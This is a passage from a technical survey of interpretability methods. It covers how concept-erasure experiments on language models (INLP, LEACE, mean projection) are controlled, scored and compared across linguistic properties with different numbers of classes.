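With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties in the rerun. For fine part of speech, the excess damage from targeted removal went from 44.2 points in the original to −9.7 in the rerun, which moved the property from first place to last when ranked by subtraction. BERT's accuracy after targeted removal hardly changed, from 12.3% to 14.6%. But INLP ran for 17 rounds instead of 13, so the control removed 765 random directions instead of 585, and accuracy after random removal fell from 56.5%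 to 4.9%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the extra rounds to chance factors such as the random seed.

The controls were also larger than the erasures they were supposed to match. INLP's 779 directions for dependency overlapped so much that they lowered the measured rank of the activations by only 629, from 739 to 110. Random directions don't overlap like this, so 779 of them deleted everything. The comparison therefore failed, and the negative scores aren't evidence that a random direction matters more to BERT than one that encodes dependency. The original experiment may have had a milder form of the same problem. A better control would lower the measured rank by the same amount as the erasure.

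Mean projection and LEACE avoid the floor because they remove few directions. Removing the same number of random directions lowered BERT's score by less than half a point. With both methods, fine part of speech ranks first, dependency second and coarse part of speech third, whether or not the effect of random removal is subtracted. The order was the same when the word was masked. This consistent ranking is better evidence than any score from the INLP experiments, but the published figures come from single runs, and probes could still identify dependency and fine part of speech slightly more often than a constant guess would.

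Another check supports the smaller erasures. If the damage comes only from losing a property, supplying the correct labels should undo it. Elazar and colleagues added the labels back after INLP and retrained the word-prediction step. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for coarse part of speech but only 73.8% for dependency, so the dependency erasure had deleted other useful information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored dependency accuracy to 96.8% after mean projection. The retraining gives BERT some extra help, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the original 94.1%.

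### Subtracting the random drop

Subtraction assumes that the damage from an erasure is the damage any edit of that size would do plus the damage specific to the concept. This is reasonable when the random drop is small. It was at most 0.41 points for mean projection and LEACE, so subtraction hardly changed the scores.

Removing 738 of 768 dimensions at random deletes, on average, 96% of the squared length of any given direction, including those that encode dependency. A random control this large therefore erases most of the concept too, so subtracting the control's effect also removes some of the concept's effect, which the subtraction was meant to isolate.

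Subtracting the effect of random interventions remains a common correction. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) ablates sets of neurons associated with a concept and reports the rise in the model's loss minus the average rise for 20 random sets of the same size. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) tests whether models of brain recordings use 63 standard features of the signal. To count a feature as used, it requires a positive excess over random removal, along with three other conditions. Of 945 combinations of model, task and feature, 648 passed. Ranking the features would require the sizes of the excesses to be comparable, but this test needs only their signs to be right. The signs can still be wrong if the control is unfair. Here the random subspace had as many dimensions as the feature had values, but the erasure may have removed a different number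 of directions.

Subtraction can also fail because the edits are too small. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset in which the answer depends on only two features, one with two classes and one with three. In one model, erasing either feature changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and erasing both raised it by 0.3. They then erased the answer label itself. A probe's accuracy at reading the label fell from 78% to 41%, but the model's accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 78.2%, so the model was still using information that the probes had missed.

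Removing a few random directions also did nothing, so subtracting that effect leaves the result at zero. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the erasures removed too little from a representation that stores the same information redundantly. This problem doesn't arise every time, since another of their models dropped 16.5 points after the same erasure of the answer label. But the possibility is a reason to doubt that BERT makes no use of phrase boundaries, which also have two classes. Erasing phrase ends did lower accuracy by 1.5 points when a blank hid the word.

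### Dividing by what was left to lose

A five-point drop in accuracy may matter more when the starting accuracy is lower. *Too Big to Fool* (2024) therefore divides each drop by the starting accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 75% counts as 6.25% and one from 60% to 55% as 8.33%. In amnesic probing, the starting accuracies are nearly identical, so dividing by them does not change the ranking. Dividing the excess by the accuracy after random removal is more useful.

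Suppose BERT starts with accuracy $A$, generic damage leaves a fraction $g$ of it, and losing the concept leaves a fraction $s$ of what remains. Then

$$\frac{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{erased}}}{A_{\text{random}}} = \frac{Ag - Ags}{Ag} = 1 - s .$$

The generic damage cancels out, so a large edit no longer limits the score as it does under subtraction, and dependency recovers to second place with 43%. But the formula assumes accuracy can fall to zero. If we set the floor at 4.67% instead, dependency's share rises from 43% to 69% and fine part of speech's from 78% to 85%.

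The formula also requires the two kinds of damage to be independent, which is implausible when random removal deletes most of the concept. It is unstable near the floor because the denominator is small there. In the INLP rerun, the share for fine part of speech is −200%, compared with 78% in the original.

Dividing the raw drop by the random drop has the opposite weakness, because the ratio becomes unreliable when the random drop is close to zero. In the rerun, mean projection and LEACE had controls of the same size, so their random results are two draws of the same experiment. For dependency, the random drop was 0.14 points in one draw and 0.41 in the other. Mean projection's 14.6-point drop is therefore either 104 or 36 times the random drop, depending on which draw we use.

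*Calibrated concept profiles* rejects dividing by the spread of the random results, as an ordinary significance test would, because a few random sets happen to include neurons the model depends on heavily. The spread keeps growing as the researcher draws more random sets, so a concept's score would depend on how many were drawn.

### Dividing by directions or by distance

The drop per direction is meaningful if every direction contributes about equally and their effects add up. INLP's later rounds violate the first condition, and the second fails at the floor, where no direction can cause much further drop. The number of directions also depends on the coordinates, as Jin and colleagues showed.

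Even with smaller erasures, which concept ranks first depends on the erasure method, the count of directions and whether the word is visible. When the word is visible, mean projection with the published counts of 45 and 12 directions puts fine part of speech first, with 0.64 points per direction against 0.60 for coarse part of speech. If we divide by the maximum ranks, 44 and 11, coarse part of speech comes first, 0.659 to 0.653. LEACE puts fine part of speech first with either count. When a blank hides the word, both methods put coarse part of speech first.

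Dividing by the measured drop in rank also has problems, though it may seem safer. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that erasing coarse part of speech with mean projection raised the measured rank by 17. A projection can't create independent directions, so the increase probably comes from the numerical threshold for counting a direction. Counting it as a negative drop would give coarse part of speech a negative score.

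Other researchers divide by the distance the edit moves the activation. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) recommends this for features from sparse autoencoders. In its data, the median edit had a length of 3.60 for the rarest tenth of features and 14.76 for the most frequent tenth, so raw effects favor frequent features. Distance describes the actual edit, which a nominal count may not. But dividing by distance corrects properly for size only if an edit twice as long has twice the effect.

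### Making the edits equal in advance

If every concept gets an edit of the same size, these corrections all produce the same ranking, because each one subtracts the same number from every effect or divides every effect by the same number.

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) removed the same number of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, for each of five linguistic properties. Each time, they removed the 96 of GPT-2's 144 heads that mattered most for predicting the property. The remaining 48 heads predicted it less accurately than always guessing the most common class, so the removals were also fairly complete.

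| Heads removed | Rise in loss | Excess over random |
|---|---|---|
| 96 at random | 3.52 | 0 |
| For named entities | 4.22 | 0.70 |
| For coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) | 3.97 | 0.45 |
| For part of speech | 3.79 | 0.27 |
| For phrase type | 3.75 | 0.23 |
| For semantic role (such as who did what) | 3.62 | 0.10 |

Named entities rank first, ahead of part of speech, although they had the smallest raw drop of the four properties in the BERT table. The models and methods differ too much for this to refute the BERT result. Equal size also has a drawback, because removing two-thirds of the heads at random already causes 83% of the rise seen for named entities. Li and colleagues acknowledge that removing a property's heads may also delete other information, and treat the result as an indicator of relative importance.

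Elazar and colleagues ran a smaller experiment of this kind. In each run, they used 60 rounds of INLP to erase the distinction between one part of speech and all the others, with the word hidden by a blank. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points for determiners (words like "the"), 3.9 for punctuation and 1.2 for nouns. The random controls lowered accuracy by up to 0.9 points, so the high ranking of determiners is fairly secure, but the effect for nouns is barely distinguishable from random damage.

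### Predicting the drop from the labels

Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021), in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, took up the question of relative importance that Elazar and colleagues had left open. They measure the size of a property by how much of the text's information its labels carry. If $T$ is the labels and $W$ the text, and the text determines the labels, this share is

$$\rho = \frac{H[T]}{H[W]} ,$$

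where $H$ is entropy, the average amount of information. They prove that, once $\rho$ is large enough, removing all information about the labels must raise a language model's loss by an amount that grows roughly in proportion to $\rho$ or faster. Their experiments on BERT and on static word vectors supported the prediction.

This may explain some of the raw order in the BERT table. Rozanova and colleagues note that damage there tends to increase with the number of classes. Named entities are an exception, with 19 classes but less damage than coarse part of speech, which has 12. However, 86% of tokens have the same entity label, so a token's label carries at most 1.2 bits of information. For coarse part of speech, where the most common label covers 32% of tokens, it carries at least 1.6 bits. The raw drops follow the information in the labels more closely than the number of classes.

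The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these experiments, because it concerns the removal of all information about a property, while INLP targets only what linear probes can read. Since $\rho$ depends only on the text and its labels, it is also the same for a model that relies heavily on part of speech and one that ignores it. $\rho$ can give a rough idea of how much damage to expect from erasing a property, but it can't replace measuring the damage in a particular model.

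## Which controls make two erasures comparable?

All of these corrections assume that the erasure removed the concept, that the random control was a fair match, and that the damage came only from losing the concept. If an assumption holds for one concept but fails for another, their scores measure different things, and no formula applied afterwards can make them comparable.

### Refitting the probe

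To check whether a concept is gone, a researcher can train a new probe on the edited activations. It's common to skip this step, remove the one direction that a probe found, and read a small change in accuracy as evidence that the model doesn't need the concept. Jiang tested this practice on small networks trained on three tasks. In each task, the concept is the answer the network has to give at every position:

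- **Parity:** whether the number of 1s so far in a string of bits is odd or even (two classes).
- **$S_3$:** the combined result of a series of reorderings of three objects (six classes).
- **Dyck-2:** how many brackets are currently open (11 classes).

Jiang trained five architectures on each task with four random seeds each, for a total of 60 networks. The architectures were a transformer, two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), and Mamba and Mamba-2, which also carry a running state from token to token. Each network had four layers, with activations 128 numbers long.

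Removing the probe's direction left the concept about as readable as before. In 58 of the 60 networks, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy. Removing every direction that the probe used, up to one fewer than the number of classes, didn't erase the concept either. LEACE erases the concept linearly without removing more directions than that, so the probe-based edit fails because it removes the wrong directions.

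On Parity and $S_3$, removing the single direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%, so the networks seemed to barely use the concept. Jiang then ran INLP until probes fell to chance or INLP had removed 100 directions, and deleted all of those directions from the running network. The table gives the average drop in accuracy as a share of the network's original above-chance accuracy.

| Task | Network | Directions removed | Probe accuracy left | Drop at 32 directions | Random, 32 | Drop at full count | Random, full count |
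|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (chance 0.50) | Transformer | 96 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| | Mamba | 72 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| | LSTM | 100 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| | GRU | 100 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| $S_3$ (chance 0.17) | Transformer | 96 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
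| | Mamba | 97 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| | Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| | LSTM | 100 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| | GRU | 100 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Dyck-2 (chance 0.09) | Transformer | 100 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| | Mamba | 100 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| | Mamba-2 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| | LSTM | 100 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
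| | GRU | 100 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

The conclusion about Parity and $S_3$ reverses. In nine of the ten rows, accuracy above chance falls by 78% to 98%, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowers it by at most 4%. The drops from removing one direction were therefore small because of the edit, and they are not evidence that the networks don't use the concept.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the networks rely on the concept. The erased concept is the answer itself, and in most of these rows the edit is at the last layer, where only a normalization step and the readout remain. An edit that hides the answer from every linear probe at that point is almost certain to lower accuracy. In one Mamba network, though, INLP brought the Parity probe down to 0.514 after removing 23 directions, and the network's accuracy didn't fall at all. Nothing else could carry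 the answer from that point to the output, so the answer presumably survived in a form that linear probes don't detect.

### Equal size or complete erasure

Jiang reports drops at 32 directions because the full counts aren't comparable across tasks. On Dyck-2, INLP always reached its cap of 100 directions, and deleting 100 random directions out of 128 already does serious damage.

The number of directions erased can change the ranking. If we subtract the random drop, Dyck-2 has the largest effect of the three tasks for the transformer at 32 directions (0.79, compared with 0.52 for Parity and 0.49 for $S_3$), but the smallest at the full count (0.35, compared with 0.94 and 0.93). The same happens with Mamba. Each task has its own network, so this isn't a ranking of concepts within one model, but the arithmetic would be the same.

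Neither column gives an ideal comparison. At 32 directions the edits are equal in rank, but INLP usually hasn't finished erasing, and it often hasn't finished at the full count either. All seeds stopped before the cap in only three of the 15 rows, and on Dyck-2 a new probe still had an accuracy of 0.31 to 0.45. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with LEACE, which would need at most one direction for Parity, five for $S_3$ and ten for Dyck-2. Removing that few random directions probably wouldn't do much damage.

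Complete erasure is harder to reach this way in larger models. Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained models with 768-dimensional activations, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, and let INLP remove up to 256 directions. Only four of 16 runs reached chance. On Parity, Pythia still lost 71% of its accuracy above chance after erasure and Mamba lost 89%, compared with 2% and 1% after removing random subspaces. On Dyck-2, Pythia lost 42% from random removal alone. Jiang calls these drops lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure, but that holds only if the removed directions carried nothing else the models needed, which the experiment doesn't establish.

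The refit check also explains a result from Rozanova and colleagues, who erased the answer label from five sentence-inference models and found that accuracy didn't change at all in two of them. After the erasure, the score of the probe for the answer went from 47.1% to 47.4% in one of these models and from 42.4% to 42.2% in the other. The edit had removed nothing a probe could measure, so the unchanged accuracy isn't evidence of whether the models use the label.

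### What a random control should match

A control matched only on rank, like the one Elazar and colleagues used, is easy to beat when the erasure is small, because a few random directions contain almost nothing in a wide activation. Rozanova and colleagues ran into this problem and tried the opposite edit, which they call mnestic probing. It keeps only the directions that INLP found and deletes all the rest:

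$$h' = \sum_{i} R_i h ,$$

where $R_i$ projects onto the directions from round $i$. Accuracy rose quickly as they added directions for the answer label or for both features combined. For one of the features on its own, it rose little faster than with random directions. This edit tests whether the kept directions are enough for the task, so it can't replace a test of whether the model needs them.

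In the random baseline for the mnestic edit, keeping as few as three random directions could preserve the model's full accuracy or lose most of it, depending on the draw. A single draw could therefore make the same feature look essential or irrelevant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* has this weakness because it drew one random subspace and reused it in three training runs. The three runs show how much the results vary with training, but not with the choice of random subspace.

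A stricter control matches the variance removed. For each probe direction, Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 closest in variance, aiming for a match within 20%. In all 32 cases tested, removing one of these matched directions eliminated at most 0.4% of the accuracy above chance. The matches may be looser than 20%, however, because Jiang widened the range whenever fewer than 200 directions fell inside it. Most probe directions carried tens of times the variance of a random one, a level that random draws rarely reach.

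Comparing variances also shows which edits are too small to interpret. In the pretrained Mamba, the probe direction for Parity had no more variance than a random direction, and removing it worsened performance by 0.02%. A probe direction can have this little variance when a researcher trains the probe on standardized activations and then converts its weights back, because the conversion inflates the weights on coordinates that barely vary. Jiang disregards any single-direction result where the probe direction has less than three times the variance of a random one.

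Other studies match the length of the removed vector. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random sparse-autoencoder features to its control set until their combined contribution is about as long as the target features' contribution. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) ablates whole blocks of a vision model. Its controls keep the length and position of each edit and remove only the link to what the block computed. For steering, *SteerCheck* (2026) draws some of its random directions from the eight directions of greatest variance.

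Matching the control on variance or length makes the test of a concept's importance stricter, perhaps too strict. High-variance directions are likely to encode other things the model uses. If so, erasing them does more than generic damage, and even a very important concept may show an effect only slightly larger than the control's. The stricter control is useful for testing whether an effect is specific to the concept, but researchers who want to know the size of the effect should also report the rank-matched figure.

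### Shuffled labels

Another control shuffles the labels to break their link to the concept, then runs the same erasure procedure. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, removing a direction learned from shuffled scores left probe performance largely unchanged, whereas removing the direction learned from the real scores made the probe fail.

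However, shuffling the labels doesn't guarantee an edit of the same size, and the mismatch depends on the erasure method. With shuffled labels, the difference between class means is sampling noise whose covariance is proportional to the covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations, so mean projection tends to remove high-variance directions. A least-squares probe multiplies this noise by $\Sigma^{-1}$, so the covariance of its weights is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$. One round of INLP with this probe therefore tends to remove low-variance directions.

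Suppose an activation has 128 uncorrelated coordinates, half with a variance of 9 and half with a variance of 1. The variance along a uniformly random direction is 5 on average. Along a direction fitted to shuffled labels, it is about 8.2 with mean projection and about 1.8 with INLP. All three controls are rank-one, but the mean-projection control removes more than four times as much variance as the INLP control.

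*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* ran three such controls for each feature: a random subspace, an erasure with shuffled values, and an erasure with random numbers in place of the feature. It also refitted a probe after each erasure. Only the comparison with the random subspace affects whether a feature counts as used, so a feature can count even if a new probe still reads it well. The 648 confirmed cases therefore met a looser standard than passing every check.

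### Differences, z-scores and percentiles

Even with a fair control, researchers can score an effect against it in several ways. They can subtract the average random effect, divide that difference by the standard deviation of the random effects (a z-score), or count the share of random draws that the concept beats (a percentile). Suppose we erase three concepts and draw 100 random controls for each:

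| Concept | Drop | Random drops | Difference | z-score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 90 draws cost 1 point, 10 cost 25 | **16.6** | 2.3 | 90 |
| B | 8 | 50 draws cost 1 point, 50 cost 3 | 6.0 | 6.0 | **100** |
| C | 9 | 99 draws cost 1 point, 1 costs 11 | 7.9 | **7.9** | 99 |

Each concept ranks first on one score. Erasing A does by far the most damage, but a tenth of its random controls happen to erase something the model depends on. This spreads out the random results and lowers A's z-score and percentile, though neither drop reflects anything about concept A itself.

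The z-score is undefined when random removal has no effect, because the standard deviation is then zero. Several of the Parity rows above are close to this case.

Percentiles are bounded by the number of draws. With $N$ draws, of which $n$ do at least as much damage as the concept, a standard p-value is

$$p = \frac{n+1}{N+1} ,$$

so it can never fall below $1/(N+1)$. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, eight of 16 concepts did more damage than all 320 of their random sets by the end of training. All eight get the same p-value, 1/321, however much their effects differ. A percentile is a sensible way to decide whether a concept has an effect beyond random damage, but a poor way to rank the concepts that do.

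The ratio of a concept's effect to a random direction's effect can depend on the model's width. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) ablated directions for 17 concepts in 29 language models. Ablating a concept's direction reduced the separation between its classes by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. The ratio is over 900, but the reduction from a random direction is about what chance predicts, $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the activations. Doubling the model's width would therefore double the ratio without changing anything about the concept, so Henry doesn't treat it as an effect size.

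Differences are the best of these for ranking, because they stay in the units of the outcome and don't depend on how many controls a researcher draws. Researchers still need to be careful with signs. In one of the models that Rozanova and colleagues tested, erasing the relation between the swapped words raised accuracy by nine points, the largest change from any erasure in that model. The model probably used this feature badly, but ranking by accuracy drop would put it last.

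### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turn two of these checks into scores. Completeness measures how thoroughly an edit changes the target concept, and selectivity measures how little it changes other concepts. They train separate validation probes on unedited activations, freeze them, and compare the probes' predictions before and after the edit. They measure the distance between two predictions $p$ and $q$ as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, $\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z |p(z) - q(z)|$.

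For a swap, the ideal result $p^*$ gives the new value a probability of 1. For a removal, it is the uniform distribution $u$ over the concept's $k$ values. If $\hat p$ is the validation probe's prediction after the edit, completeness is

$$C_{\text{swap}} = 1 - \mathrm{TV}(\hat p, p^*), \qquad C_{\text{removal}} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat p, u) .$$

Selectivity compares the predictions for another concept before the edit ($p_j$) and after it ($\hat p_j$), and $m$ is the largest distance possible:

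$$S = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{TV}(\hat p_j, p_j)}{m}, \qquad m = \max\big(1 - \min p_j,\ \max p_j\big) .$$

Reliability is the harmonic mean of average completeness $C$ and average selectivity $S$ over a test set, $R = 2CS/(C+S)$. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but low completeness, so its reliability is low.

For example, suppose that after a swap from singular to plural, the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. If the prediction for another two-valued concept moves from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4), the distance is 0.2, the largest possible distance is 0.8, and selectivity is 0.75. Reliability is then about 0.82.

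Canby and colleagues applied this to BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs, editing the last layer at the position of the blank. The target was the number of the subject. The other concept was the number of a different noun just before the blank, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys ___ the door". They tuned each method for the highest reliability:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
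|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear swap | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear swap | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes the activation across each probe's decision boundary instead of deleting the component. It is nearly twice as reliable as INLP, and it reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero at most settings. More reliable edits generally changed BERT's behavior more, so a concept can rank as more important just because its edit was more complete.

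The best method also varied by layer. The nonlinear swaps, which follow the gradient of a small neural-network probe, were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9 but less reliable in layers 10 to 12. Using one method in every layer would favor concepts found in the layers where that method works well.

The low completeness of the removals is harder to interpret. Canby and colleagues attribute it to removal itself, because no English sentence has a subject without number, so the validation probes were never trained on anything like the edited activations. But the score also penalizes a probe that has lost all information about number and falls back on the most likely answer. About 70% of their test sentences have singular subjects, so if such a probe gave "singular" a probability of 0.7 every time, the removal would score a completeness of only 0.60. The validation probes were also nonlinear,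 while INLP and R-LACE target linear information. Linear validation probes gave the removals higher completeness, but the methods ranked in the same order.

This is the reverse of Jiang's approach, which trains a new probe after the edit. Canby and colleagues object that the model is not retrained, so information that only a new probe can find may be useless to it. In the example where an activation stores a value twice, as $(y, y)$, deleting the first copy defeats a frozen probe that reads that copy, while a refitted probe reads the second. The relevant result depends on which copy the model reads, and neither probe can determine that. Refitting is the safer check before claiming that the model works without a concept, because if no newly trained linear probe can find the concept, a frozen linear readout can't be using it either.

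The selectivity scores cover only one other concept, the nearby noun's number, so an edit could leave that intact and still destroy tense, topic or anything else that nobody probed.

### Restoring the labels

Restoring the correct labels after an erasure checks more broadly for collateral damage, because it doesn't require a list of other concepts. Elazar and colleagues did this by attaching each label to the activation as a vector of 32 learned numbers, then retraining the word-prediction step.

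The right baseline is an unedited model given the same labels and retraining, which scored three to four points above the original BERT. Against that baseline, coarse part of speech recovered almost completely. Fine part of speech, at 92.7%, fell about five points short, although it was only 1.4 points below the original BERT's 94.1%.

A full recovery doesn't prove that the edit was selective because, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, retraining can teach the model to use the label as a substitute for other lost information. For instance, if erasing part of speech also deleted the distinction between common and rare words, the label "determiner" would restore much of it. An incomplete recovery is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the edit also removed other information.

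### Correlated concepts

A matched random control can't separate two concepts that occur together. Let $A$ be the grammatical number of the subject and $B$ that of the noun next to the blank, each coded as 1 or −1, and suppose they agree in 90% of sentences, so their correlation is 0.8. The activation is $(A, B)$, and the model's logit difference equals $A$ regardless of the value of $B$.

Erasing $B$ with LEACE gives

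$$(A, B) \;\to\; (A - 0.8B,\ 0) .$$

In the 90% of sentences where the two nouns agree, the logit difference shrinks from 1 to 0.2 in absolute value. Its sign never changes, so accuracy stays the same, but $B$ appears to matter a lot when measured by logit difference or KL divergence. Removing a random direction from a wide activation would barely change $A$, so $B$ would still appear to matter in any comparison with random removal.

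Any edit that hides $B$ from linear probes, not just LEACE, has to change the first coordinate, because that coordinate alone predicts $B$ with 90% accuracy. The researcher could instead fit the eraser on a balanced sample, in which the two nouns agree half the time. The edit then gives $(A, 0)$ and doesn't change the model's output, but on ordinary text a new probe can still predict $B$ from $A$. Complete erasure and selective erasure therefore conflict when concepts are correlated, and the researcher has to say which one the experiment pursued. Canby and colleagues balanced the data for their validation probes but not for the probes that defined the edits, because they wanted to see how much damage such correlations do in realistic conditions.

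Balanced data doesn't help when the model itself stores two concepts along overlapping directions. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, work out the cost. If unit directions for $A$ and $B$ have a dot product of $\rho$, projecting out $B$ leaves only $1 - \rho^2$ of the squared length of $A$. A linear edit can remove $B$ and keep $A$ exactly, but it has to stretch some activations by a factor of at least

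$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}} .$$

This factor is 1.15 at $\rho = 0.5$, 2.3 at 0.9, and 7.1 at 0.99. If the directions are identical or opposite, no linear edit can do it.

In the extreme case, $A$ and $B$ point in opposite directions. One test fixed them this way in 30 small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. LEACE reduced detection of $B$ from an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.50, as intended, but it also more than doubled the error in reconstructing $A$, from 0.020 to 0.044. Anyone who attributed the total damage to $B$ would also be counting the damage to $A$.

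To handle near-duplicates, the EEG study groups features in the same family whose correlation is at least 0.8 and counts only the one with the largest drop in each group. This barely changed the totals for each family, so duplicates weren't inflating them. But the drops can't show which feature in a group the model uses, because erasing any one of them also removes most of the others.

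## How should concepts with different numbers of classes be compared?

Two erasures can be hard to compare if one concept has two classes and the other has 45, even when both erasures are complete and well controlled. Elazar and colleagues suspected that class counts explained part of the large gaps between the properties they studied, but left controlling for class count to future work.

### What changes with the number of classes

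Erasing a concept with k classes can require removing up to k − 1 directions, so the limit rises with the number of classes. Concepts with more classes also seem to take up more of the activation space in practice. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) measured the effective number of dimensions a model uses to represent a text's language. This number grew with the number of languages, reaching up to half of the available dimensions. These dimensions overlapped with the ones that encode meaning, so erasing language identity would probably damage other information too.

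The number of classes, and how evenly they are spread, also changes what a probe can score by guessing. In Elazar and colleagues' data, a probe identified named-entity types with 93.5% accuracy, the highest of the six properties. But always guessing the most common class already scores 86.1%. If $a$ is the probe's accuracy and $m$ the accuracy of that guess, the share of the possible improvement that the probe achieves is

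$$\frac{a - m}{1 - m} .$$

Named entities score 53%, the lowest of the six, while coarse and fine part of speech score 89% and 88%. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses a related correction for models that answer four-option questions about an erased concept. It subtracts the chance level of 0.25 from the accuracy both before and after erasure, then divides the second result by the first.

This correction matters for judging whether an erasure is complete, so Canby and colleagues' completeness score includes the number of classes. It doesn't help rank the effects on BERT's word predictions, because those have the same floor whichever concept is erased.

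More classes can also mean more information to lose, though the number of classes is a poor guide to how much. Suppose a concept has 19 classes and one of them covers 86% of tokens. Its entropy is highest when the other 18 classes share the remaining 14% equally:

$$-0.86 \log_2 0.86 - 0.14 \log_2 \frac{0.14}{18} \approx 1.17 \text{ bits} .$$

A concept with four equally common classes has an entropy of 2 bits. If erasing the 19-class concept lowers accuracy by 9.5 points and erasing the four-class concept lowers it by 4, the four-class concept ranks first per class (1 point compared with 0.5), but the 19-class concept ranks first per bit (at least 8.1 points compared with 2).

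### Coarse and fine part of speech

The 12 coarse part-of-speech tags are groupings of the 45 fine ones. For example, "is" and "are" have different fine tags, but both have the coarse tag "verb". The mean activation of a coarse class is a weighted average of the means of its fine classes, so making all the fine means equal also makes the coarse means equal. Linearly erasing the fine tags therefore also erases the coarse tags, along with up to 33 more directions.

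So it is unsurprising that the fine tags score as more important. In the rerun by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, erasing them with the word visible lowered BERT's accuracy 4.0 times as much as erasing the coarse tags with mean projection, and 5.9 times as much with LEACE. With the word hidden, the ratios were 2.7 and 3.0. The matching random removals barely lowered accuracy, so the difference comes from distinctions that the coarse tags ignore, such as number and tense, rather than from the larger edit.

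Other scores also depend on how fine the labels are. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) graded the same predictions of word meanings against fine and coarse labels. The best models scored 94–95% on the fine labels and about 98.7% on the coarse ones. On a set of hard items, the ranking of models barely changed, because every model was graded on the same labels. When concepts are ranked, each has its own labels, so differences in granularity could change the order.

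It would help to know whether the fine or coarse tags are closer to the model's own categories. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022) grouped words that models represent similarly and compared these groups with human categories. In most cases, switching from fine to coarse tags doubled the agreement. This is some evidence that the coarse tags are closer, but merging tags also makes it easier for any group of words to match a tag. The damage from erasing the fine tags also shows that BERT depends on more than the coarse distinctions.

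### Dividing by classes or by bits

When each drop is divided by a measure of size, the fine tags stay in first place only if the ratio of the fine drop to the coarse drop is larger than the ratio of their sizes. There are 3.75 times as many fine classes as coarse ones, so dividing by the number of classes ranks the fine tags first when the word is visible and the coarse tags first when it is hidden. Dividing by the published direction counts gives the same rankings.

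The published class counts and majority shares limit the entropy to between 3.0 and 5.3 bits for the fine tags and between 1.8 and 3.3 bits for the coarse ones. The fine tags therefore have at most about 3.0 times the entropy of the coarse tags, and the ratio could be that high only if three coarse tags covered 95% of all tokens, which is not true of English. Per bit of entropy, the fine tags rank first when the word is visible, and almost certainly when it is hidden.

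Label entropy is only an upper limit on the information that an erasure could remove. To estimate how much information about the labels the activations contain, researchers subtract a probe's average cross-entropy loss from the label entropy. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) divides this estimate by the label entropy to get a percentage. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), these percentages averaged 88% for part of speech and 80% for dependency labels. For those two properties, dividing by the information in the activations instead of the label entropy would change the scores only modestly. The change would be larger for noisy labels. In the word-meaning study, most of the best models' errors on fine labels involved distinctions that human annotators did not reproduce reliably. Such distinctions increase the label entropy, but the model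 may not represent them.

If $L$ is the probe's loss before erasure and $L'$ the loss of a refitted probe afterwards, the label entropy $H[T]$ cancels out of the estimated information removed:

$$(H[T] - L) - (H[T] - L') = L' - L .$$

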